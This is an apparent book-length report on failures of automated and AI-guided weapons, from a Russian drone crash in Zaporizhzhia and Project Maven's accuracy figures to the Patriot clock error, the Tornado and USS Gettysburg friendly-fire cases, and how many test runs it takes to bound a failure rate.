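Navigation clearly failed at the end. The Insider reports that the drone could not get around a building near the petrol station, and Hindustan Times identifies the wall as that of an apartment building. Until then, navigation had worked well enough to bring the drone to the right part of a city without a radio link. The last stretch is harder in one respect, because guidance that keeps an object centred in the picture steers straight at it and doesn't by itself measure how close the wings are to a wall beside the flight path. Human pilots also fly into walls, so this failure is little evidence about autonomous targeting in particular.

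Neither recognition nor navigation determines whether the petrol station was a lawful target. A petrol station is normally a civilian object. It might become a military objective if it fuels an army's vehicles, but even then the attacker has to weigh the risk to civilians nearby. The published accounts do not establish whether military vehicles refuelled there, and a classifier would return the label "propane tank" in either case.

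If the drone had worked as intended, it would have hit a propane tank in a city, close to people taking shelter, and might have killed more of them than the crash did. Better target recognition would not have made the attack more lawful. If the station was civilian, the fault was in the target list, much as it was in the case of the engine-heat weapon and the bus.

Spider's Web reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have since put plastic covers around propane tanks to confuse the drones' software. The covers could work if the software recognizes the tanks by their outline, but a drone that cannot find a tank may fly on and hit something else.

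### Why both armies automated the last stretch

Most AI guidance in this war is last-mile autonomy, in which a person still picks the target. Both armies now use it routinely, largely because of jamming.

The radio link between a pilot and a drone often fails in the last seconds of an attack because the drone is flying away from the pilot and towards a jammer near the target. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from the target, the jammer is beside the target, and both transmit with the same power. When the drone is one kilometre from the target, it is nine kilometres from the pilot, so the jammer's signal reaches it 9², or 81, times as strongly as the pilot's. At 100 metres from the target, the ratio is 99², or about 9,800.

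Armies have other ways around jamming. Russia was the first to use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't affect, on a large scale. In 2025 it began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals, and it relied on them more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. Ukraine put more effort into software on the drone. Hindustan Times points out that a drone without a control link also doesn't reveal where its operator is. A drone that also chooses its own target keeps both advantages for the whole flight, which helps to explain why both armies are testing such drones.

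Ukraine's defence ministry tested last-mile products from seven companies in September 2026. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

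This is good evidence that several companies can make software that follows a moving vehicle to impact. It doesn't give a precise hit rate, because a drone that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time. The test also mostly measures tracking and guidance. Its published conditions don't include camouflage, decoys or civilian vehicles, so a drone could pass without being able to tell an armoured vehicle from a delivery van.

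### Hit rates and missing totals

The ministry also said that the number of hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no starting number, so hits could have risen from 50 to 500 or from 5,000 to 50,000. It also did not say how many attempts failed. If 1,000 attempts first produced 500 hits and 20,000 later produced 5,000, hits would have risen tenfold while the hit rate halved. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* calls the same increase a rise in strikes, which blurs the difference between attacks made and targets hit. The increase probably shows that the army is using many more of these drones, but it is not evidence that the drones have become more accurate.

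The guidance company The Fourth Law says its TFL-1 module starts at $150, adds 10 to 20 percent to a drone's cost and raises hit rates two to five times. A fivefold rise is possible only if fewer than one drone in five hit its target before, which may well be the case under heavy jamming. If the module doubles the hit rate and adds 15 percent to the cost, each hit becomes about 42 percent cheaper, so an army could find it well worth buying even at the low end of the claim. But the claimed increase comes from the seller and is hard to check without the original hit rate.

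Ihor Matviyuk, the director of Aero Center, another Ukrainian drone manufacturer, gave a less favorable figure. He told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged, but he gave no counts. He thought it would work in a massive offensive, when vehicles are moving in the open. His remark suits his company's products, which leave the final command to an operator, but a developer of automatic targeting has little reason to understate how well it works.

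Both claims can be true. Suppose pilots find 100 camouflaged vehicles, and under jamming their drones hit only 20. If software can lock on to 45 of the vehicles and hits 40 of those, it doubles the number of hits even though it can't lock on to most of the targets. The Fourth Law measures how often a drone reaches its target, while Matviyuk was describing how often the software can lock on to one. An autonomous weapon depends much more on Matviyuk's figure, because it has no pilot to point out the vehicles the software misses.

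### Where Maven's 60 percent comes from

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software to find objects in drone video. According to the same Military Times article, Maven correctly identifies objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures come from a Bloomberg feature by Katrina Manson. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) summarised the feature in February of that year, so the tests can't be more recent than that, but the figures are often repeated as if they described the current system.

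The comparison was also narrower than "objects" suggests. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* specifies that the people in it were analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, an American army formation, and notes that the training data came largely from deserts. An article carried by Nordot says the task was identifying a tank and the bad conditions were snow, so a figure for tanks has been applied to everything Maven analyzes.

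The summaries leave out how often Maven labelled something else as a tank, how large the tanks appeared in the pictures and how long the analysts had to look at them. The 24-point gap is still fairly good evidence that trained people were better at this task at the time, but it isn't enough to estimate how many strikes based on Maven's detections would hit the wrong target.

Manson's later interviews help to explain the low scores. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), she describes how American forces first used the software in Somalia. It assessed each video frame separately, so the marker around an object flickered as the software found it in one frame and lost it in the next. It also marked far too many things, and the analysts soon stopped using it. The developers had to choose between marking a person with a box and using a coloured blob, which could hide a weapon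 on the person's shoulder. Later, the software found someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the software was not adapted to snow or tanks. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that American teams gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find targets. This fits the laboratory results on distribution shift and suggests that a score can become too high or too low within days. Manson also reports that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on board American drones.

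Newer claims about Maven are more favourable but lack numbers. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over the computer-vision part of the programme in 2022, states in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its models now meet or exceed human performance in detection, classification and tracking. It may be right, given how much image recognition has improved, but a buyer would want to know on which objects and in what weather. In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson (2026), who used to direct analysis at the agency, calls computer vision mature for spotting changes and following vehicles, but is more cautious about the hardest task, identifying objects well enough for targeting. Telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, for example, still requires detailed labels that must be kept up to date as the enemy modifies and camouflages its equipment.

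The name "Maven" now refers to two things. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the software that recognises targets from the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that maps those detections alongside radar data, intercepted signals and other data, and helps staff plan strikes. CSIS reports that the platform's performance has improved dramatically since 2024, but this is not a recognition rate. Its best figure is that, in exercises, about 20 people using the platform matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. That figure doesn't show whether the staff had correct information about each target.

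### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The missiles apparently hit the location the Americans had aimed them at. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the target data still listed it as military.

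The error was years old by the time of the strike. Satellite pictures show that new walls and entrances had separated the school from the base by 2017, and that the school had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that one American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the people who approved the strike worked from the old entry.

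Better sensors on the missiles would probably not have helped. A weapon that flies to coordinates uses its sensors to check its own position, and these missiles were where they had been programmed to go. Even a camera that compared the building with a stored picture of the target could have found a perfect match, because the building was on the target list. To correct the error, the missiles would have needed software that could recognise a school and was authorised to call off the attack.

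Early reporting attributed the bombing of a school in Iran to human error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and people familiar with the bombing, who blamed the analysts who build target lists years in advance. Albergotti suggests that software might have prevented the error, since comparing old and new satellite pictures or searching the internet could have revealed the school. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, also thought it was a strike on given coordinates and not a failure of AI.

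In September 2026, officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation told reporters that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, had relied too much on the Maven Smart System, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, according to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target. The software may therefore have met its specification in February while its users relied on a check that it did not include.

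The officials also blamed haste and staff cuts. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to several minutes. The Pentagon had reduced Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the Minab site. It is uncertain whether a review would have caught the error, but such reviews include mapping the civilians around a target.

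A UN fact-finding mission went further that month, finding that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure went beyond negligence. The mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon says the strike is still under investigation, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September. The account of how staff used Maven therefore depends on anonymous officials, though their description of the outdated data agrees with commercial satellite images.

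### What the combat record leaves out

The record has no reliable total of attacks, so nobody can turn known mistakes into an error rate or compare that rate with a human pilot's. Three deaths would be a far higher rate per drone if Russia had launched 20 autonomous drones at Zaporizhzhia since May than if it had launched 2,000. Even for the group of about six drones on July 6, the published accounts describe how only one drone's flight ended.

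Knowing who was hit is even harder, especially when the weapon is autonomous. A remotely controlled drone sends video until shortly before impact, so its operators can often see whom they are about to kill, but a drone without a link sends nothing. In Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine is testing its own weapons that select targets independently, and the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says that no civilians have died there. That may be true, but Ukraine has no free access to the places where those drones come down.

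The same difficulty applies to Ukraine's Hornet drones. A weapons expert quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) says Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs the drones onto military targets as they find them. Satellites or other drones may later show a burnt truck on a supply road, but they are much less likely to show whether the driver was a soldier or a civilian.

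Ukrainian and Russian investigators each collect the enemy drones that fall on land their own side holds, and neutral observers rarely reach the wreckage first. Each side is therefore best placed to document the other's mistakes and has little reason to publish its own. The wreckage is also a skewed sample, because a drone that explodes on its target tends to destroy its computer. Investigators therefore learn most from drones that failed to explode.

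Missed targets leave even less evidence. If a drone flies over a tank without recognising it and later crashes in a field, the crash looks much like the result of jamming or a flat battery. The army that launched the drone may never learn the cause, and the enemy may never know that the tank was in danger.

Some errors are also recorded as successes. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, reports that the Zaporizhzhia drone selected and struck the petrol station, although according to more detailed accounts it hit a wall. A researcher who counted hits from such entries would wrongly conclude that the drone reached its target, and would also credit it with recognising the target, although whether it did is unknown.

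These gaps matter for any treaty that allows last-mile autonomy but bans autonomous weapons. The two kinds of drone can share the same hardware, so inspectors would often have to rely on what they could read from a recovered module, as Hindustan Times notes. The specialists in Zaporizhzhia could read theirs because it was unencrypted, but encrypting such modules would be easy.

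## Investigations of accidents with automated weapons

When an army's weapon fails and its own people die, investigators can usually get the software, the surviving equipment and the crew's account, which outsiders did not have in Zaporizhzhia. The best-documented cases involve air-defence missiles, whose computers have classified targets automatically for decades. These computers apply written rules to radar tracks and don't use neural networks, but their crews, like a drone's user, can't tell from a label whether it is correct.

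### A clock error at Dhahran

The Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile system whose crew can fire the missiles themselves or let the computer do it. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, the Patriot battery guarding the air base at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud ballistic missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, attributes the failure to software. The auditors read the relevant programs and machine instructions themselves, so the evidence about the cause is unusually direct.

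After the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the detection time to calculate where it should appear next. The system then processes only the echoes from the range gate, a window around that position. If the object appears there, the system confirms that it is a Scud and can fire. If the range gate is in the wrong place, the system loses the Scud, which is a false negative.

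The computer's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless repeating fraction, 0.000110011..., much as one third is in decimals. The registers held 24 bits, which left 23 digits after the point, so the computer worked with

838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046

This is too small by about 0.00000009537, or one part in a million. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the error was

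3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

GAO lists a range gate shift of 687 metres after 100 hours. With a clock error of 0.3433 seconds, that implies a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. But elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,676 metres a second, which would make the shift about 575 metres.

| Hours running | Clock error | Shift listed by GAO | Shift at 1,676 m/s |
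|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 46 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 115 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m | 575 m |

The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. Army officials told the auditors that the system cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 percent, which happens after about 20 hours. At either speed, the shift at Dhahran was five times that limit.

But the rounding should have been harmless, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If the software converts both times in the same way, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of the error. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves less than two millimetres.

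*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, by the computer scientist Robert Skeel, explains why the error did not cancel. During the war, programmers adapted the twenty-year-old software to fast ballistic missiles and added a routine that converted clock time more accurately, but they inserted it in only some of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The software then subtracted a rounded time from an accurate one, which left the whole error of 0.3433 seconds in the result. Skeel bases this account on "further inquiries" without naming who answered them, and the auditors don't mention it. It is still the better explanation, because rounding alone would not have moved the window by hundreds of metres.

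### Why nobody caught it in time

Patriot's designers expected it to defend against aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours to avoid being found. Tests based on that plan would have been short. After four hours, the clock error is 0.014 seconds. An aircraft flying at about 1,500 miles an hour, the highest speed the designers expected, travels only nine metres in that time. A system's operational profile is the mix of conditions it will meet in use and how often it will meet each. Patriot's profile changed in the Gulf, where it ran for days beside an air base instead of for a few hours in a field.

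If the wartime changes introduced the mismatch, as Skeel says, longer tests before the war would probably not have caught it. The Army would have had to repeat a long test after each of the six software changes it made during the conflict. It ran an endurance test only after the war.

Patriots had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders decided against attaching external ones because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did attach them, and their data gave the first sign of trouble. On February 11, the Army office responsible for Patriot received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach the 50 percent limit after 20 hours, but the officials did not calculate this. They thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run the system for eight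 hours at a time.

The Army released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 it told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way, but it did not specify how long was too long. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so its crew had not restarted it since about the day of that message. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and would have set the clock back to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, a day after the soldiers died, because the Army needed time to arrange air and ground transport.

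The clock error explains why the Patriot battery did not fire, but a correct clock might not have saved the victims, because a missile fired on time could also have missed. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds, and *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long public dispute about this.

### The Tornado that matched the rules

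In the early hours of March 23, 2003, local time, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot missile battery's computer misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the battery. The Patriot crew fired, and the missile killed both men on the jet, whom MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names as Kevin Main and David Williams.

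The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which had the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from American witnesses. The inquiry found eight contributory factors, none of them a coding fault. The computer applied its classification rules as written. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, a British minister's report blamed a "system error", which could wrongly suggest that the computer malfunctioned.

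Those rules were too broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base matched them. The investigators thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Running the classifier on recordings of friendly aircraft coming in to land would probably have exposed the problem. As with the engine-heat weapon and the bus, checking the program against its specification would not have.

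The rules also took account of IFF, or identification friend or foe, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The battery queried the Tornado and received no answer. Ground crew had checked the aircraft's encrypted IFF before engine start and found it working, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that did not trigger the cockpit warning. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but their positions did not show whether the IFF had power. There were procedures for flying home with a failed IFF, but the crew had no reason to use them because they didn't know it had failed.

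All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF mode. The battery had not loaded the codes for it, perhaps because it lacked its normal links to headquarters. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, though they may not have made much difference, since a power failure could have disabled both modes.

An IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the absence of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. UPI (2003) put the number of aircraft over Iraq at more than 1,000 a day. If one in 1,000 had no working IFF and Iraq fired one anti-radiation missile every ten days, there would be about ten friendly aircraft that failed to reply for each missile fired. The real rates are unknown, but the example shows why the other classification rules needed to be strict.

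The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without IFF. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from other units. People still made the decision to fire, so the battery was not acting as an autonomous weapon.

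The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But a crew that waits when a real anti-radiation missile is coming may lose its radar and perhaps be killed. The soldiers followed their rules of engagement. Human approval added little protection because the crew had almost no information that the computer lacked.

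### The F/A-18 and the Defense Science Board

On April 2, ten days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to UPI, White wrote in his last e-mail home that one of the main worries was avoiding American Patriots.

Much less is public about the Patriot shootdown of a Navy jet. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two Patriot batteries mistook the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports that the Army took more than 20 months to release its findings and that the published summary did not explain the misidentification. If both batteries ran the same software on similar radar data, their agreement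 was only weak evidence that the target was a missile.

One journalist's account suggests a malfunction. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic problems with the newly upgraded Patriot had contributed to White's death. In an interview reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Riggs says operators' screens showed ballistic missiles where there were only friendly aircraft or an empty sky. Riggs also says a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, once ran into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot. If this is accurate, tighter classification rules might not have been enough, because some of the tracks they were applied to were false. The summary of the official inquiry does not settle the matter.

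In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Nobody on the ground is reported to have died.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Fox News quotes its verdict of "substantial success", which is fair in one respect, since Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriots destroyed all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles they fired at. But they also shot down two friendly aircraft, which made up 18 percent of the 11 objects they brought down. The numbers are small, but a detector with these results would have high recall and poor precision.

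According to SpaceNews, the task force concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. It also found that the systems for identifying friendly forces performed poorly, and that the Army could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors on the battlefield. The Tornado case suggests that giving operators a larger role would achieve little without fixing the other two problems, because a larger role would not have given the Patriot crew a view of the wider airspace.

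Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force as saying that the problem behind the shootdowns was "not exactly a surprise". The task force was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

People can make the same mistake without any automatic classification. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. NDU Press (2023) attributes the shootdown partly to an IFF failure on the helicopters. The pilots also flew past to inspect the helicopters but mistook them for Soviet-designed Hinds, which look quite different.

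### The jets that appeared as "unknown"

On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against missiles and drones fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The cruiser fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The two crew members of the first jet ejected just before the missile reached it, and both survived. The second missile missed the other jet by about 30 metres. Gettysburg's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

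The Navy published its investigation almost a year later with many passages blacked out. According to findings quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Gettysburg's IFF had failed repeatedly. The display sometimes showed stale data or left out replies in one of the IFF modes, and the system sometimes failed to match IFF data to tracks from the network through which ships and aircraft share radar data. A Navy officer told reporters that the problems between IFF and other systems were not confined to Gettysburg or to cruisers, and that they required software fixes. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that connects its warships' sensors and weapons. It has not published the faulty code or explained what triggered the failures.

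The investigators also found faults in Link 16, a data link that lets ships and aircraft share information automatically. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* describes one of its messages, in which each participant reports its own position and identity. The link on Gettysburg had been noticeably worse for weeks, and on the evening of the accident it failed from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The ship fired at about 11:25 p.m., more than two hours after that outage ended. However, the investigators also listed a problem with the position messages among the ship's deficiencies, and a link can be running without delivering all of them.

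Two radars were also working below full capability. Because a helicopter was landing on Gettysburg, the crew had to reduce the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the firing. The radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead malfunctioned, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). All four of the crew's sources of information had some kind of trouble within a few hours that night, whereas a crew with four sources would normally be fairly safe if only one failed.

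The jets therefore appeared on Gettysburg's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for Houthi cruise missiles. As far as the published findings show, the ship's equipment only failed to mark the jets as friendly and people judged them hostile, whereas Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile.

An "unknown" label means little when IFF is broken, but the people on duty didn't know it was broken. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning, and nobody had told them about the malfunction. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. A display that marked a track as "IFF not available" instead of "unknown" might have prompted somebody to ask on the radio.

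The investigators nevertheless put most of the blame on people. They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that people across the carrier's group had enough information and time to prevent the accident. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, and the officer supervising the carrier group's watch did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

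Poor preparation made these errors more likely. Gettysburg had sailed with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of tankers had cut a joint exercise from ten days to two. The ship's crew had not helped plan that night's air strikes and did not understand when or how the jets would return.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to a lack of joint training, of cohesion and of crew members willing to challenge a bad decision. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, then describes the IFF and radar malfunctions a few paragraphs later. Accident statistics compiled from such summaries would count this accident as pure human error, although the Navy found the faults serious enough to repair across the fleet.

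### Which checks could have caught the faults

Most of these accidents involved several kinds of fault, so a case can appear in more than one row of the table below. The table omits White's F/A-18 because the reason for the misidentification is not public.

| Kind of fault | Where it occurred | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding fault | Dhahran: accurate time conversion in only some places | A run of several days after every software change |
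| Coding fault | Gettysburg: IFF software, details unpublished | Trials with several ships and aircraft connected together |
| Wrong specification | Dhahran: an assumption that crews would run the system for only a few hours | Asking crews how long they leave it on |
| Wrong specification | Tornado: rules covering anti-radiation missiles worldwide | Playing friendly flights through the classifier |
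| Hidden equipment fault | Tornado: dead IFF without a cockpit warning | An IFF query and reply after take-off |
| Hidden equipment fault | Gettysburg: IFF failures unknown to the new shift | A test query to a known friendly aircraft at each change of shift |
| Misplaced trust | Tornado: a crew trained to trust the computer's label | Drills that include false alarms |
| Misplaced trust | Gettysburg: a belief that IFF and Link 16 were working | Drills in which IFF fails without notice |

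Reading the code would have helped only with the coding faults. Mathematical proof can rule out some arithmetic errors, but a proof about Patriot's clock would have required someone to specify that the clock might run for 100 hours. The other faults lay in the rules, the equipment and the training, often where one organisation's responsibility ended and another's began. For example, neither the Tornado's crew nor the crew of the battery below could have known about the other's problem, which was the aircraft's power supply in one case and the battery's missing codes in the other.

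Some of these checks are easy to add. After the Tornado inquiry, a senior British commander recommended an IFF test between every aircraft and a controller after take-off, and a cockpit warning that covers every type of IFF failure. Other checks add risk in combat. A rule that Gettysburg could not fire on an "unknown" track without confirmation from a second source would probably have protected the jets, but it would also have given a real cruise missile more time to reach the carrier. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy forces in the region more than 200 times since October 2023.

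Choosing the right check is also easier after an accident. Investigators at Dhahran knew to look at the clock, but engineers in 1990 would have had to pick it out from thousands of things that might go wrong.

### Faults without accidents

Accident investigations can't show how often such faults exist without harming anyone, because they begin with a failure and work backwards. Dhahran had six Patriot batteries, and batteries elsewhere used similar software. A battery with a badly shifted range gate would have appeared to work normally until a Scud came towards it. The Army learned of the error before anyone died only because Israeli crews had attached recorders.

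IFF can also fail without causing an accident. Gettysburg's IFF had already failed several times on that voyage without the ship firing at a friendly aircraft. More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting in the region, and the software problem extended across the fleet, but the Navy has not said how many ships it affected or for how long. If an aircraft's IFF failed over Iraq in 2003 but the aircraft met no Patriot battery on its way home, a board of inquiry would have had no accident to examine.

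Without such counts, the risk can look large or small. If each aircraft flew once a day, 1,000 aircraft a day made about 14,000 flights between the start of the invasion on March 20, 2003 and White's death on April 2. Two shootdowns in 14,000 flights is one in 7,000. But most of those aircraft had a working IFF or never came near a Patriot. If only 20 approached a battery with no working IFF on a path that resembled a missile's, the Patriots shot down one in ten of the aircraft at risk. The published record isn't detailed enough to determine which figure is more accurate.

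Near misses might fill part of this gap, but few become public. On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Nothing published so far connects this loss to automatic classification. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reports that a US official told CNN such near misses have been common in the strait, but it gives no number.

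Armies are also more likely to investigate thoroughly when the victims are their own. British investigators had the Tornado's flight recorder and the cooperation of the Patriot's owners. If a similar weapon misclassified a farmer behind enemy lines, its owners might never learn of the mistake, and the farmer's family could not request its classification rules. Drone boats have also had accidents in trials, which are one of the few settings where someone can count the uneventful runs as well as the failures.

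## Trials and test statistics

Testers can count every run in a trial, including those in which nothing went wrong, so they can estimate how often a weapon fails. However, a useful estimate takes more runs than most people expect.

Suppose an army wants to show that its new weapon fails in fewer than 1 run in 1,000, where a failure might be an attack on the wrong vehicle. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of getting through *n* runs without a failure is

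(1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is 0.001 and *n* is 3,000, this comes to 0.0497. A weapon that fails once in 1,000 runs therefore has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 runs cleanly, and a worse weapon has a smaller chance. Statisticians express this by saying that 3,000 clean runs show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The exact number comes from setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *n*:

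*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

If one run fails, the army needs more runs to support the same claim. The chance of at most one failure is the chance of none plus the chance of exactly one:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

With *p* at 0.001, this falls to 0.05 at about 4,700 runs.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
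| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The testers have to choose between the two columns before they start. If they plan to stop after 2,995 runs if none fails, but continue to 4,742 if one does, a weapon that fails once in 1,000 runs gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 percent.

Confidence of 95 percent also doesn't mean that a weapon that passes is 95 percent likely to be good. If every manufacturer submitted a weapon that failed once in 1,000 runs, about one in 20 would pass, even though all of them were bad. The test can also reject good weapons. A weapon that fails once in 2,000 runs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure.

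At ten runs a day, 3,000 runs take 300 days. Destroying a $400 drone in each run would cost $1.2 million in total, which an army can afford, but using a $1 million missile in each would cost $3 billion. Most tests are therefore far smaller. In the Ukrainian defence ministry's September test of last-mile guidance, each team had up to three attempts. Even three hits out of three would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that a drone misses less than 63 percent of the time.

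### What the calculation assumes

The formula multiplies the probabilities of separate runs, which is valid only if the runs are independent. Suppose the army flies 30 runs a day for 100 days, and the day's light determines whether the camera works. All 30 runs each day then succeed or fail together, so the army has 100 independent results rather than 3,000. One hundred results without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent.

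The runs also have to match the weapon's operational profile. Suppose one run in 200 includes a soldier who surrenders, which gives 15 such runs in 3,000. If the weapon holds fire in all 15, the testers can be 95 percent confident only that it would attack fewer than 18 percent of surrendering soldiers. The overall figure of 1 in 1,000 would still be correct for that mix of runs, but the risk to a surrendering soldier could be much higher.

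Finally, the software has to stay the same. If the manufacturer issues an update every two weeks and the army manages ten runs a day, each version gets 140 runs, enough to rule out a failure rate above about 2 percent. Results from earlier versions are still useful evidence, especially if the change was small and affected a separate part of the program. Engineers have to judge how much weight to give them, because the formula doesn't cover this.

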